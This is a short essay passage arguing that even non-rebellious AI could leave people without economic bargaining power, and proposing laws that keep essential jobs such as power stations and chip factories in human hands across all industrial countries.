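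Even AI that never rebelled could leave people with little bargaining power. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that once AI generates all wealth, people will have no leverage to ensure they are treated well. Whoever controlled the AI would no longer need other people's work.

People could try to preserve their leverage by keeping some essential jobs in human hands, for example in power stations and chip factories. A company that did this voluntarily would probably have higher costs than a competitor that automated everything, so the law would have to require it. The requirement would also have to apply in every country with enough industry to sustain an AI, because a single self-sufficient supply chain would end the AI's dependence on people.
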